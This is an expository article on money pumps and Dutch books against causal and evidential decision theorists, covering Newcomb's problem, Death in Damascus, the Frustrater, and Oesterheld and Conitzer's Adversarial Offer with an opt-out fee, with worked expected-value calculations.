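# Money pumps and Dutch books against causal and evidential decision theorists

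## Two theories of choice, and what it means to exploit an agent

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose when it is uncertain what will result. The standard rule is to choose the act with the highest expected value, which is the sum of the values of the act's possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Philosophers disagree about which probabilities to use. Under causal decision theory (CDT), an agent should choose the act with the best expected causal consequences, holding fixed whatever the act cannot influence. Under evidential decision theory (EDT), an agent should choose the act with the highest expected value conditional on performing it.

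Causal and evidential decision theory usually agree, but they disagree when a choice is a sign of something good or bad that it does not cause. Philosophers have used such cases to build sequences of offers in which followers of one theory or the other knowingly end up poorer than they had to. Dutch books and money pumps are the two standard forms of these sequences.

### Newcomb's problem

In 1969, Robert Nozick published the case that divides the two theories and named it after William Newcomb, the physicist who first formulated it. An agent faces two boxes, a transparent one that holds $1,000 and an opaque one that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take the opaque box alone ("one-boxing") or take both ("two-boxing"). Before the agent chooses, a reliable predictor forecasts the choice and puts the million in the opaque box only if the forecast is one-boxing. The choice has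 no causal effect on the forecast. The agent knows all of this.

| | Forecast: one box | Forecast: both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Suppose that the predictor is right 90 per cent of the time, whichever way the agent chooses, and that every dollar matters as much to the agent as the last. Wells, in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb’s Problem*, works with these assumptions. An evidential decision theorist asks how much money to expect given each choice:

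One box: 0.9 × $1,000,000 + 0.1 × $0 = $900,000

Both boxes: 0.9 × $1,000 + 0.1 × $1,001,000 = $101,000

One-boxing has an evidential value $799,000 higher than two-boxing. With these prizes, its evidential value would still be higher at any predictor reliability above 50.05 per cent.

A causal decision theorist starts from the fact that the million is already in the box or already absent. Let *p* be the agent's probability that it is there. The choice cannot change the contents, so the same *p* goes into both sums:

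One box: *p* × $1,000,000

Both boxes: *p* × $1,001,000 + (1 − *p*) × $1,000 = *p* × $1,000,000 + $1,000

Two-boxing is worth $1,000 more than one-boxing whatever *p* is. The table shows this without probabilities, since in each column the payoff for two-boxing is $1,000 higher. Decision theorists therefore say that two-boxing dominates one-boxing. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, this holds even if the predictor is perfectly accurate, because a one-boxer who finds the million would still have had $1,000 more by taking both boxes.

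Readers who find the predictor far-fetched can substitute a Prisoner's Dilemma between psychological twins, where the other twin's choice replaces the forecast. Two people who think alike must each cooperate or defect, with no contact between them. Each does better by defecting whatever the other does, but each one's cooperation is strong evidence that the other is cooperating too.

### Conditioning on an act and supposing that one performs it

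The evidential formula comes from Richard Jeffrey's work of 1965. Armendt writes it as a sum over the possible consequences *C* of an act *A*. With *u* for the value of an outcome, it reads:

V(A) = Σᵢ P(Cᵢ | A) × u(A & Cᵢ)

The term P(C | A) is an ordinary conditional probability, the probability of *C* and *A* together divided by the probability of *A*. For CDT there are several formulas. David Lewis's version of 1981 is among the simplest:

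U(A) = Σᵢ P(Kᵢ) × u(A & Kᵢ)

Each *K* is what Lewis called a dependency hypothesis, a complete account of how the things the agent cares about do and do not depend causally on what the agent does now. Two of these matter in Newcomb's problem. In one, the million is in the box, so one-boxing would bring $1,000,000 and two-boxing $1,001,000. In the other, the box is empty, so one-boxing would bring nothing and two-boxing $1,000. The formula uses the unconditional probability of *K*, which is the only difference between the two theories in this case.

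Robert Stalnaker proposed an older causal formula to Lewis in a letter of 1972. It uses the probability that a state would obtain *if* the agent were to do *A*. When the outcome of an act is a matter of chance, these probabilities need not add up to one. For example, it may be neither true that an untossed coin would land heads if it were tossed nor true that it would land tails. Lewis's version avoids this difficulty. The two formulas agree in Newcomb's problem.

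Conditioning on an act means treating "I do this" as evidence and revising one's opinion about everything it bears on, including the past. When causal theorists suppose that one performs an act, they hold fixed everything the act cannot affect and ask what would result. If a coin of unknown bias lands heads, this is evidence that the next toss will land heads too, though the first toss has no influence on the second. Similarly, someone who heard that a sensible woman at the edge of a cliff was about to jump might well infer that she was wearing a parachute. But when she is deciding whether to jump, she should not reason that if she jumped, she would be wearing one.

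Some evidentialists deny that the two theories ever recommend different choices. Ellery Eells argued in the early 1980s that an agent who knows her own beliefs and desires already has the evidence that her choice would give her about the prediction. The probability of the million is then the same whichever act she chooses, so EDT also favours taking both boxes. Critics, including Lewis, replied that some agents lack that much self-knowledge and that a theory of choice should cover them too. Wells takes EDT to favour one-boxing, as do Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*. The exploitation cases require an agent whose choice still gives her new evidence about the prediction.

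### Ratifiable acts

A causal theorist can also treat her own choice as evidence. An act is ratifiable if it is still causally best once the agent is sure she will perform it. Jeffrey introduced the idea to bring EDT closer to CDT, and others later restated it in causal terms.

Two-boxing in Newcomb's problem passes the test. An agent who is sure of taking both boxes thinks the opaque one is probably empty, and taking both is still better by $1,000. One-boxing fails because an agent who is sure of taking only the opaque box expects to find $1 million in it, but would gain another $1,000 by taking the other box too.

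In some problems, whichever straightforward option an agent settles on, another then looks better. Allan Gibbard and William Harper took an example from literature in 1978. A man has an appointment with Death at midnight and can spend the night in Damascus or Aleppo. Death is good at predicting where he will be and will wait for him there. Once the man is sure of staying in Damascus, Aleppo looks safer, and vice versa, so neither choice is ratifiable. Tossing a coin to decide is ratifiable if he has one whose outcome Death cannot foresee. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on CDT treats as open the question of what a rational agent should do when no option is ratifiable, or when several are. A seller who can predict a customer's choices could use such a problem to exploit the customer.

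### Dutch books and money pumps

A Dutch book is a set of deals, each acceptable to the agent when it is offered, that together guarantee a loss. The usual targets are agents whose degrees of belief violate the laws of probability. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*, the agent considers each bet in the basic book fair, with an expected value of zero, and the loss appears only when one adds up the bets.

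A shorter Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy supplement of the same title gives a minimal example. Someone believes a statement and its negation each to degree 0.51. She will pay 51 cents for a ticket worth $1 if the statement is true, and the same for a ticket worth $1 if it is false. A bookie sells her both, so she pays $1.02 for tickets that together are certain to return exactly $1.

This book is synchronic, since the bookie can sell both tickets at once. A diachronic book is one spread over two or more times of choice. Lewis devised one against people who plan to revise their beliefs in the wrong way, and small numbers make it easy to follow. Suppose that a man gives rain tomorrow a probability of 0.5. He thinks that if it rains, the chance that the organisers will cancel the match is 0.6. But he also plans, on learning that it is raining, to put that chance at only 0.5. Today the bookie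 sells him three bets, all fair by his present opinions:

- for 30 cents, a bet that pays $1 if it rains and the organisers cancel
- for 30 cents, a bet that pays 60 cents if it stays dry
- for 5 cents, a bet that pays 10 cents if it rains

He has spent 65 cents. If tomorrow is dry, he collects 60 cents and is 5 cents down. If it rains, he collects 10 cents on the third bet and sells the first back to the bookie for 50 cents, which is what he now thinks it is worth, so he is again 5 cents down. Talbott (2001) describes another book of three wagers, with a loss of 2 cents, and classes it as diachronic because the last wager cannot take place at the same time as the others.

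A money pump is a sequence of trades that leaves the agent where it could have stayed, but with less money. Gustafsson (2022) retells an example from the 1950s in *Money-Pump Arguments*. A dean has offered a candidate a full professorship at $5,000. The candidate would prefer an assistant professorship at $6,000, because it pays much more. He prefers an associate professorship at $5,500 to the assistant one, because it has more prestige for slightly less money. He prefers the full professorship to the associate one for the same reason. The dean swaps the contracts one after another and charges $20 for each swap. After three swaps, the candidate has his original offer back and is $60 poorer.

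The dean exploits the candidate's cyclic preferences, while the bookie exploits a mismatch in degrees of belief. Gustafsson counts Dutch books as money-pump arguments about beliefs, so the two are not sharply distinct. Writers normally count either against the agent only if the agent knows the whole set-up in advance and the bookie knows no more than the agent, since a rational agent can lose money to someone better informed.

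### Sure losses, expected losses and missed gains

The ticket buyer's 2 cents are a sure loss because they are gone whether the statement is true or false. An expected loss is a loss on average. A man who pays $6 for a ticket worth $10 if a fair coin lands heads has an expected loss of $1, though half the time he comes out $4 ahead. With a missed gain, the agent ends up no poorer than before but could have ended up richer.

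In this debate, an agent is exploited when it accepts a sure or expected loss that some available sequence of choices would avoid. A two-boxer who misses the million in Newcomb's problem is not exploited, because he leaves with at least $1,000 and has paid nobody anything. Oesterheld and Conitzer, who are critics of CDT, concede this and add that no theory could guarantee its followers the largest prize in every situation. Someone could always set up a problem that rewards people for following a rival theory. Such problems can make an agent miss a gain, but they don't provide a general way to make him lose money when he could have walked away losing nothing.

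It is also hard to make money by offering Newcomb's problem to causal decision theorists. They can work out that the opaque box will probably be empty for them, so they will not pay more than the visible $1,000 to play. The common complaint that one-boxers end up richer is therefore a separate objection from exploitability, and causal theorists have their own reply to it. Oesterheld and Conitzer think that a voluntary loss would also be more troubling in practice, because few people expect to meet Newcomb's predictor, whereas anyone who could take money from causal decision theorists would have a reason to seek them out.

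In this debate, showing that an agent faces a sure loss is a stronger criticism than showing that it faces an expected one. An expected loss depends on a choice of probabilities, and CDT and EDT disagree about which probabilities to use, so saying that an agent loses money "in expectation" may already assume one of the theories. The ticket buyer loses 2 cents whichever probabilities are used.

### Choosing over time

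The candidate in the dean's office loses his $60 partly because he never looks ahead. How an agent handles a series of choices can matter as much as what it prefers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* illustrates this with Ulysses, whose ship will pass the island of the sirens. He can have the crew tie him to the mast and get home somewhat humiliated. If he sails unbound, he will face a second choice, between carrying on home with his dignity intact and staying on the island for good. Before he sails, he ranks getting home unbound first, getting home tied up second and staying on the island last, but he knows that once he hears the song he will want to stay.

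Under myopic choice, an agent treats each decision as if it were the only one. A myopic Ulysses sees that the ropes are unpleasant, declines them, hears the song and never gets home. A naive Ulysses, who picks the best overall plan without asking whether he will stick to it, also never gets home. Under sophisticated choice, an agent correctly predicts its own later choices and takes them into account when choosing now. A sophisticated Ulysses works backwards from the second step. He sees that if he sails unbound he will stay on the island, which is worse than being tied up, so he accepts the ropes.

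Resolute choice means adopting the plan that looks best at the outset and carrying it out, whatever one would prefer at later steps. A resolute agent in effect chooses a policy, which specifies what to do at every choice point and after every observation. Taken literally, this would have Ulysses sail past the Sirens without being tied to the mast. But defenders of resolute choice usually have in mind agents whose basic attitudes stay the same, whereas the song changes what Ulysses wants. Even for agents with stable attitudes, the proposal is contentious. If the agent really prefers the other option when the moment comes, it is hard to say what acting against that preference would amount to. And if the agent cares about keeping to plans, that concern arguably belongs in the description of the outcomes from the start.

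A sophisticated candidate foresees the third swap and refuses the second, so the dean's scheme fails. The candidate ends up as an assistant professor, $20 poorer but in a post he prefers to his first offer. Gustafsson describes another order of offers that exploits this candidate too. The dean first asks for a small payment to let him keep the full professorship and end the matter there. If he refuses, the dean will offer the associate post, and if he refuses that as well, the assistant post. At the last step he would take the assistant post over the full professorship. Foreseeing this, he would take the associate post at the step before. The alternative to paying is therefore the associate post, which he likes less than the full professorship minus a small fee, so he pays at once to keep a post he already had.

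Ulysses is also an example of dynamic inconsistency, which means preferring in advance a later choice that one can foresee not preferring when the time comes. The Sirens' song changes what Ulysses wants, but a causal decision theorist can be dynamically inconsistent with no change in what he wants. Suppose he hears about Newcomb's problem a week before the predictor examines him. His dispositions can still affect the forecast, so by his own causal standards he should want to become a person who takes one box. Once the predictor has made the forecast, the same standards favour taking both. Causal theorists can accept this, and hold that it is rational to cultivate the disposition and irrational to act on it. Evidential decision theorists face a similar problem. Wells describes a case in which an agent can look at a piece of evidence before choosing. Whatever she sees, EDT will then require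 the choice she had hoped not to make. Agents in either position may be willing to pay beforehand to keep the later choice from arising, and a bookie can collect the payment.

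## The Adversarial Offer: selling boxes to a predictable causal decision theorist

Death in Damascus has no stable choice, because once the man settles on one city, the other looks safer. Oesterheld and Conitzer built a sale with the same structure, which they call the Adversarial Offer. A seller offers two closed boxes, B1 and B2, at $1 each, and the buyer may take one or neither. Yesterday the seller predicted what he would do and put $3 into each box that she expected him to leave. If she expected him to take B1, only B2 contains money, and if she expected him to take neither, both do. Buyer and seller agree that her prediction is right with a probability of 0.75. The buyer is risk-neutral, so he values a gamble at its average payoff. He has no randomising device whose result the seller could not foresee.

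His gain or loss, after paying for the box, depends on the forecast:

| | Forecast: B1 | Forecast: B2 | Forecast: no purchase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy B1 | −$1 | +$2 | +$2 |
| Buy B2 | +$2 | −$1 | +$2 |
| Buy nothing | $0 | $0 | $0 |

When the buyer takes a box, the chance that the seller forecast wrongly and left $3 in it is 0.25. Her expected gain on the sale is therefore:

$1 − 0.25 × $3 = $0.25

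Over a thousand sales, the seller would collect $1,000 and pay out about $750. An evidential decision theorist makes the same calculation before choosing and declines the offer. Anyone else can also decline at no cost, which is why the loss counts as exploitation and not just bad luck.

The seller knows what she forecast and the buyer does not, but this difference does not explain his loss. Oesterheld and Conitzer describe a version in which an outside predictor fills the boxes and hands them to a seller who never looks inside. Seller and buyer then have the same information, and the buyer's loss is the same.

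### Why the causal decision theorist buys

The figure of 0.25 is the probability that a box holds money given that the buyer takes it. CDT does not allow him to use it, because taking a box today has no effect on what the seller did yesterday. He has to use the opinion about the contents that he held before treating his own choice as evidence. Let *p*₁ and *p*₂ be his probabilities that the seller forecast B1 and B2, and *p*₀ his probability that she forecast no purchase. These add up to 1. B1 holds money if she forecast anything other than B1, and the same goes for B2:

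P(money in B1) = *p*₀ + *p*₂

P(money in B2) = *p*₀ + *p*₁

The two probabilities add up to 1 + *p*₀, which is at least 1, so at least one of them is 1/2 or more. The causal value of buying that box is at least 1/2 × $3 − $1 = $0.50. Walking away is worth $0, so it is never the best option by causal standards, whatever the buyer believes about the forecast. This is because the seller always fills at least one box, so the boxes contain at least $1.50 on average, and each costs only $1.

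Suppose the buyer is sure the seller expected a purchase but has no idea which box she expected him to choose. Then *p*₁ and *p*₂ are both 0.5, each box has an even chance of holding money, and each is worth $0.50 to him after subtracting the price. Another buyer thinks he seems like someone who would choose B1, so he puts *p*₁ at 0.7, *p*₂ at 0.2 and *p*₀ at 0.1. For him, B1 has a 0.3 chance of holding money and a causal value of −$0.10, while B2 has a 0.8 chance and a causal value of $1.40. He therefore buys B2, expecting a profit.

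Once he has paid, he knows which box he took. Because the seller is right three times out of four, he now thinks the box is worth 75 cents. He could have foreseen this change of mind. The Adversarial Offer is harder for a causal theorist to accept than Newcomb's problem because the buyer himself comes to agree with the critic and regret his choice, whereas a two-boxer does not.

### How little foresight the seller needs

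A seller who is right 75 per cent of the time can profit by offering a prize of $3, but a much less accurate seller can also make money. A causal decision theorist will always buy one of the boxes, so a seller who guesses at random between them is right half the time. Suppose the seller does slightly better and is right with probability 1/2 + *e*. If the prize is *x* dollars, her expected gain is $1 − (1/2 − *e*) × *x*, which is positive when *x* is below 2/(1 − 2*e*). The buyer's better box has a causal value of at least *x*/2 − 1, which is positive when *x* is above 2. So if the prize is between $2 and $2/(1 − 2*e*), the buyer will buy a box and the seller can expect to profit.

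If a seller is right 55 per cent of the time, *e* is 0.05 and the prize can be anything between $2 and about $2.22. With a prize of $2.10, the causal value of the better box is at least 5 cents, and the seller's expected gain is $1 − 0.45 × $2.10, or about 5.5 cents a sale. This gain is small, but she can repeat the offer.

The first defence of CDT, that nobody can predict its followers, would thus require them to be completely unpredictable. Oesterheld and Conitzer doubt that people are. They compare the offer to rock-paper-scissors, where players also want to avoid the move their opponent expects, yet most people fall into patterns. One online bot built to predict its opponents' moves had reportedly played about 2.2 million rounds by October 2020 and won 61 per cent more often than it lost, which is about 62 per cent of the rounds that were not draws. People who play a bot for fun may take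 less care than people with money at stake, but the seller needs a much smaller edge than the bot had.

A causal theorist could reply that anyone so predictable is not really following CDT. This would save the theory by applying it to fewer agents. But it would also mean that a computer program whose source code the seller had read could never follow CDT, however it made its choices, and Oesterheld and Conitzer find that conclusion unsatisfactory.

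### The Frustrater

*Why Take Both Boxes?*, by Spencer and Wells, had already described a similar case. An agent may take an envelope containing $40 or one of two boxes, A and B, which together contain $100. A reliable predictor called the Frustrater has put all $100 in B if he predicted A, all of it in A if he predicted B, and $50 in each if he predicted the envelope. The causal values of the two boxes always add to $100, so at least one box is worth $50 or more, and CDT never recommends the envelope. But if the predictor is right 90 per cent of the time and his errors are split evenly between the other two options, an agent who takes a box gets only $7.50 on average.

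The Adversarial Offer works like the envelope case, with walking away in place of taking the envelope, except that the agent pays for the box they choose. In the envelope case, an agent who takes a box misses a gain but pays nothing.

Spencer and Wells think that the envelope is the only rational choice, although they also defend two-boxing in Newcomb's problem. They attribute one-boxers' greater wealth to their surroundings, since one-boxers nearly always choose in a room that contains over $1 million and two-boxers in a room that contains $1,000. That explanation doesn't apply to the Frustrater, where the envelope and the boxes contain $140 in total whoever is choosing. Surroundings do differ in the Adversarial Offer, where the boxes contain $6 in total if the seller expects the person to decline and $3 if she expects him to buy. But an expected buyer can still keep his dollar by declining,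 so his surroundings don't explain his loss.

In a second case, the Semi-Frustrater, Spencer and Wells depart further from orthodox CDT. An agent presses a white or a black button and receives the contents of the matching box. The predictor has put $100 in the box he expected her not to choose and nothing in the other. Pressing with the right hand earns an extra $5, but the predictor is 90 per cent reliable about right-handed presses and no better than chance about left-handed ones. People average $15 with the right hand and $50 with the left. Yet whichever box holds the money, pressing a given button with the right hand pays $5 more than pressing it with the left. Spencer and Wells still recommend the left hand, which means rejecting the dominance principle that causal theorists usually rely on to defend two-boxing.

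They hold instead that causal value should guide an agent only when she can know which option has the most of it, and would still know this after deciding on that option. Two-boxing in Newcomb's problem passes this test, but no option in the Frustrater does. In *Newcomb, Frustrated*, Borchert and Spencer merge the two problems into one to show how hard it is to defend both two-boxing and taking the envelope.

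Some causal theorists do not share the intuition that the envelope is the right choice, so Spencer, in *An argument against causal decision theory*, tries to argue without it. He adds an earlier choice between two rooms. Room 1 contains $35, and in Room 2 the agent will face the Frustrater. Spencer's premise, the Guaranteed Principle, is that a rational agent strictly prefers a decision in which some option is sure to yield a given sum to one in which every option is sure to yield less, because a perfectly rational agent never has reason to prefer fewer options. Room 2 offers a sure $40, so by this principle a rational agent should enter it.

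A causal decision theorist who knows her own habits takes the $35. Before she enters a room, she treats her later choice as an event to predict, and she expects that in Room 2 she would pick a box that is probably empty. If she thinks the predictor is almost perfect, entering Room 2 is worth close to nothing to her. Spencer puts its value at $26 in an example with a less reliable predictor. He considers Room 1 a sensible choice for someone who would take a box in Room 2, and thinks her mistake is being disposed to take one. He doesn't argue from the fact that she ends up with less than she could have had, because he thinks two choices can each be rational and still add up to a sure loss. Someone who thinks exploitability proves nothing can therefore still use his argument, provided they accept the Guaranteed Principle.

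### Buyers who dislike risk

The envelope is also the safe option, and people may favour it because they dislike risk. Solomon (2025), in *Risk-averse Causalists aren't so easily frustrated*, argues that risk aversion explains the intuition and that a causal theorist can accommodate it. He uses Lara Buchak's formula, which starts from an option's worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, multiplied by a reduced version of the probability of doing at least that well. Solomon's example of a reduction is squaring, so a probability of 0.5 counts as 0.25.

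Take an agent who gives a probability of 0.5 to the Frustrater having forecast the envelope and 0.25 to each of the boxes. A box then has a 0.75 chance of yielding at least $50 and a 0.25 chance of yielding $100:

Value of a box: 0.75² × $50 + 0.25² × $50 = $31.25

A risk-neutral agent with the same beliefs would value the box at $50. The cautious agent prefers the $40 envelope, even though all her probabilities are causal. But Solomon concedes that she would again prefer a box if she became sure enough that the predictor foresaw her choosing the envelope, because both boxes would then contain $50.

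He also considers an agent who deliberates in stages. She leans towards whichever option looks best, revises her beliefs about what was predicted to reflect that leaning, and repeats this until nothing changes. If the predictor is right 90 per cent of the time, she ends up about 85 per cent confident that she will take the envelope. She is then indifferent between all three options, so taking the envelope is permissible for her but not required.

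Oesterheld and Conitzer stipulate a risk-neutral buyer, so this reply does not affect their verdict on him. The stipulation is hard to fault, because CDT permits risk neutrality and most people have little reason for caution with a dollar or two at stake. A critic of CDT needs only one kind of agent who follows the theory faithfully and loses.

Caution would not help the buyer much either. Under the squaring rule, a box with probability *q* of holding money is worth −$1 + *q*² × $3. A buyer who thinks the two boxes equally likely to hold the money values each at −$0.25 and declines, but one who gives B2 a 0.8 chance values it at $0.92 and buys. Declining is no more stable than before, because once a buyer is confident that he will decline, he thinks each box has at least a 75 per cent chance of holding $3, which makes buying one worth at least $0.69 even to a cautious buyer. If he deliberates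 in stages, and the seller's errors are spread evenly over the other options, he ends up only about 5 per cent confident that he will decline.

The seller can also raise the prize. If she is right 90 per cent of the time and offers $5, the cautious buyer who thinks the boxes equally promising values each at $0.25, and she gains 50 cents a sale. Risk aversion of this strength protects some buyers from weak predictors, because the seller must be right more than 75 per cent of the time, instead of more than half, to be sure of both tempting the buyer and making a profit.

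### Tossing a coin

A buyer could choose his box by flipping a coin whose outcome the seller cannot predict. Because the seller has filled at least one box, the buyer finds money at least half the time and gains at least 50 cents on average instead of losing money.

CDT, however, never requires the buyer to toss the coin. The causal value of tossing it is the average of the causal values of the two boxes, which cannot exceed that of the better box. If he thinks B2 is more likely to hold money, he should buy B2. If he thinks the boxes are equally good, he may toss the coin, but he may also break ties alphabetically, and then the seller can predict him again. A seller who worries that the buyer will toss the coin could put an extra cent in B1 every time, which may break the tie.

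Arif Ahmed devised a case in which a man facing Death in Damascus can pay a merchant a small fee to toss a coin that decides which city he goes to. Death cannot predict the toss. In *On Dicing with Death*, Lu works through Ahmed's numbers, with survival worth 10 units. The causal values of going to the two cities add up to 10, so at least one of them is always worth 5 or more, while the coin is worth 5 minus the fee. CDT therefore never recommends paying, however small the fee. Yet people who choose a city themselves nearly always meet Death, while people who use the coin escape half the time.

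Lu defends CDT by arguing that, without some account of how Death predicts so well, it is unclear whether such a predictor could exist alongside a coin he cannot predict. This objection is weaker against the seller of boxes, who only needs to be right somewhat more than half the time and needs no special powers over coins.

The seller can also discourage the buyer from tossing a coin by leaving both boxes empty whenever she predicts that he will randomise. She may not be able to predict how the coin will land, but Oesterheld and Conitzer point out that the decision to toss it should be as predictable as any other. This measure alone may lose her the sale, because a buyer who thinks she expects him to randomise will also think the boxes are empty, and CDT then allows him to decline. To keep him interested, she could offer a larger possible prize the more likely he thinks it is that both boxes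 are empty, but she would need to know a good deal about his beliefs.

A simpler method is for the seller to watch the buyer and remove the money before he opens a box if she sees him toss a coin. Tossing the coin now causes the boxes to be empty, so its causal value is about −$1, and every causal decision theorist avoids it. He then faces the original offer again and loses 25 cents on average. A buyer who could randomise in secret would avoid this loss, but he would have to do it in his head, and the rock-paper-scissors players suggest that people are not very good at that.

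### Insisting on a stable choice

A causal theorist might instead rule out acts that are not ratifiable, but this would rule out all three of the buyer's options. If he is sure of taking B1, he thinks it has a 25 per cent chance of holding money and B2 at least a 75 per cent chance, so he expects at least $1.50 more from B2. The reverse holds if he is sure of taking B2. If he is sure of walking away, both boxes look like good buys.

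If the buyer can toss a coin that the seller cannot predict, and she does not penalise him for using it, then choosing a box by coin toss is ratifiable and earns him money. But if she leaves both boxes empty whenever she expects him to randomise, tossing the coin is not ratifiable either, because a buyer who is sure he will toss it expects empty boxes and would rather keep his dollar.

A weaker rule requires an agent to choose a ratifiable act if one exists, and otherwise lets him choose an unratifiable one. Spencer and Wells describe two versions. If the agent ranks the unratifiable acts by causal value, he buys a box and loses as before. If he ranks them by evidential value, he compares −$0.25 for a box with $0 for walking away, so he walks away and avoids the loss without using a coin. He would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, where two-boxing is the only ratifiable act.

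The rule of choosing ratifiable options has a serious drawback, which Spencer and Wells illustrate with a case from Brian Skyrms. An agent picks one of three shells, J, K or L, after a reliable predictor has put money under them based on his prediction. If he predicted J, there is $1 under J and nothing under the others. If he predicted K, there is $9 under K and $10 under L, and if he predicted L, there is $9 under L and $10 under K. J is empty in both of these cases. Only J is ratifiable, so the rule requires the agent to take it, even if she is confident that the predictor expected another choice and left J empty. People who pick K or L usually get $9.

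In *More troublesome sequential choices*, Schwarz defends CDT by disputing that it recommends buying a box. Oesterheld and Conitzer assume that the buyer evaluates the boxes using his beliefs from before he deliberated. Schwarz prefers a version of CDT on which any option the agent chooses must have the highest expected utility at the time of choice. On that version, the buyer cannot rationally settle on either box or on walking away, so he should remain undecided. If the seller cannot predict how the buyer's indecision will end, the indecision works like the coin, and the buyer does better on average than an evidential decision theorist who walks away with nothing.

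If the seller can foresee it, no stable state exists, not even indecision. Schwarz then finds walking away intuitively better than buying, and sees no appeal in the idea that buying is right. He would also understand someone who said that the norms of rationality do not cover this case, so that no option is permissible and none forbidden. Neither answer gives the customer much protection. The intuition that he should walk away needs a supporting principle, which CDT does not supply, and if the norms do not cover the case, no norm requires him to keep his dollar.

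### Using a set of probabilities

The earlier calculations all assume that the buyer assigns one probability to each possible forecast. Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest that he may instead hold a set of probability assignments. He could then judge each act by the assignment that is worst for it. If one assignment in the set gives B1 only a 25 per cent chance of containing money, and another does the same for B2, each box has a worst-case value of −$0.25. Walking away is worth $0 on every assignment, so he walks away.

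This works against sellers of any accuracy, provided that for each box the set includes the opinion he would have after buying it. His worst case for a purchase is then at least as bad as the loss the seller expects him to make, so he refuses every sale on which she expects a profit. He still takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem, because doing so is better by $1,000 on every assignment. If he has an unpredictable coin, he also has a reason to use it that the orthodox buyer lacks. At least one box holds money on every assignment, so choosing a box by coin flip has an expected gain of at least 50 cents even in the worst case, while buying a particular box may have an expected loss.

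Borchert (2023), in *Unspecific Evidence and Normative Theories of Decision*, gives a reason for holding a set of probabilities in cases like the Frustrater. An agent can use a long record of successful forecasts to estimate how likely a box is to be empty if she takes it. But CDT needs the probability that the box is empty before she takes her own choice into account, and the record doesn't provide that. She could try to calculate it from how likely she thinks she is to take each option, but the answer would shift as she deliberated. In Borchert's view, she should not have a precise probability, so CDT makes no recommendation, and if someone invents a precise probability and loses money, the losses result from that invention rather than from CDT.

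If this is right, CDT alone gives no verdict in Newcomb's problem either, and its defenders must add the dominance principle to recover two-boxing. Dominance doesn't settle the Adversarial Offer, because neither box is better than walking away under every forecast. The buyer needs a further rule for choosing with a set of probabilities. A natural one, from the philosopher Isaac Levi, permits an act if it has the highest expected value on at least one assignment in the set. Borchert notes that the envelope never meets this condition in the Frustrater, and that walking away never meets it in the Adversarial Offer, since on every assignment one of the boxes is worth at least 50 cents.

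The worst-case rule protects the buyer, but he has to give up a principle that some philosophers accept, namely that a rational agent should always be willing to take one of two complementary bets. B1 and B2 are roughly complementary, since if one is empty the other is full. An agent with a single probability assignment is always willing to buy one of them, which is how the seller makes her money. Borchert identifies another drawback, which is that judging acts by their worst case can lead an agent to turn down new information.

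## The opt-out fee: turning an expected loss into a sure one

A buyer in the Adversarial Offer loses 25 cents on average but gains $2 one time in four. A sure loss would be a stronger criticism of CDT. A seller who predicted perfectly would inflict one, since every box she sold would be empty. Oesterheld and Conitzer wanted a sure loss even when the seller is right only 75 per cent of the time.

### Why a refund does not work

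The causal decision theorist regrets his purchase as soon as he has paid, so the seller can make his loss certain by charging him to undo it. Suppose the seller offers to take back the unopened box and return his dollar, less a fee of 10 cents. The buyer now values the box at 75 cents, so he prefers the 90 cents. He ends up with no box and 10 cents poorer.

This works only if the refund comes as a surprise. A buyer who knows the terms in advance foresees that he would return whichever box he bought. Buying either box then has a causal value of −$0.10, while walking away costs nothing, so he doesn't buy. Without the refund, he would have bought a box and lost 25 cents on average. To make money from a buyer who looks ahead, the seller has to sell him the chance to opt out before offering him the boxes.

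### Sunday, Monday and Tuesday

Oesterheld and Conitzer call their design the Adversarial Offer with Opt-Out. On Sunday, the seller makes her forecast and fills the boxes. On Monday, she offers to cancel Tuesday's sale if the buyer pays her $0.20. If he refuses, the sale goes ahead on the usual terms. He knows all the rules from the start, but he cannot commit on Monday to what he will do on Tuesday. The seller does not try to forecast whether he will pay the fee.

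He could refuse both offers and keep all his money. But a causal decision theorist knows on Monday that he would buy a box on Tuesday, because by causal standards at least one of them will then look like a bargain. He may not know which box he would take, but he thinks it would have only a 25 per cent chance of containing money:

Refuse the fee: 0.25 × $3 − $1 = −$0.25

Pay the fee: −$0.20

He therefore pays, and is 20 cents poorer whatever is in the boxes.

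CDT does not let him use the figure of 0.25 when he chooses a box on Tuesday, so it may seem odd that he can use it on Monday. But Monday's calculation is causal too. Refusing the fee has no effect on the forecast, so he holds the forecast fixed and asks what would result. Suppose he is sure that the seller expected a purchase, but has no idea which box he would choose. If she forecast B1, there is a 0.75 chance that he will buy B1 and lose $1, and a 0.25 chance that he will buy B2 and gain $2:

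0.75 × (−$1) + 0.25 × $2 = −$0.25

The sum is the same if she forecast B2. On Monday, he treats Tuesday's purchase as an event to predict, and her forecast is evidence about it. On Tuesday, he is choosing whether to buy, so he no longer treats the purchase as evidence of her forecast. Each box is then worth 50 cents more to him than its price, and his valuation of going ahead has risen by 75 cents since Monday.

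The highest fee he would pay depends on the seller's accuracy. If she is right with probability *q*, the box he buys has a probability of 1 − *q* of containing money. In dollars, refusing the fee is worth:

(1 − *q*) × 3 − 1 = 2 − 3*q*

He will therefore pay anything up to 3*q* − 2 dollars. The limit is 25 cents if she is right 75 per cent of the time, 70 cents at 90 per cent, and $1 if she is always right. If she is right two-thirds of the time or less, he pays nothing, because he expects at least to break even on Tuesday. A less accurate seller can still collect a fee by reducing the prize. With a prize of $2.10, a seller who is right 55 per cent of the time can charge up to 5.5 cents.

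The original seller earns 20 cents a customer from the fee and 25 from the boxes, so if she thinks a customer would buy a box, she should hope he doesn't opt out.

Risk aversion may help a buyer refuse the boxes, as Solomon argues for the Frustrater, but it makes the fee more attractive to anyone who still expects to buy a box. Under the squaring rule, buying a box with a 0.25 chance of containing $3 is worth −$1 + 0.25² × $3, or about −$0.81. A risk-averse buyer who expects to buy it would therefore pay up to 81 cents to avoid the sale.

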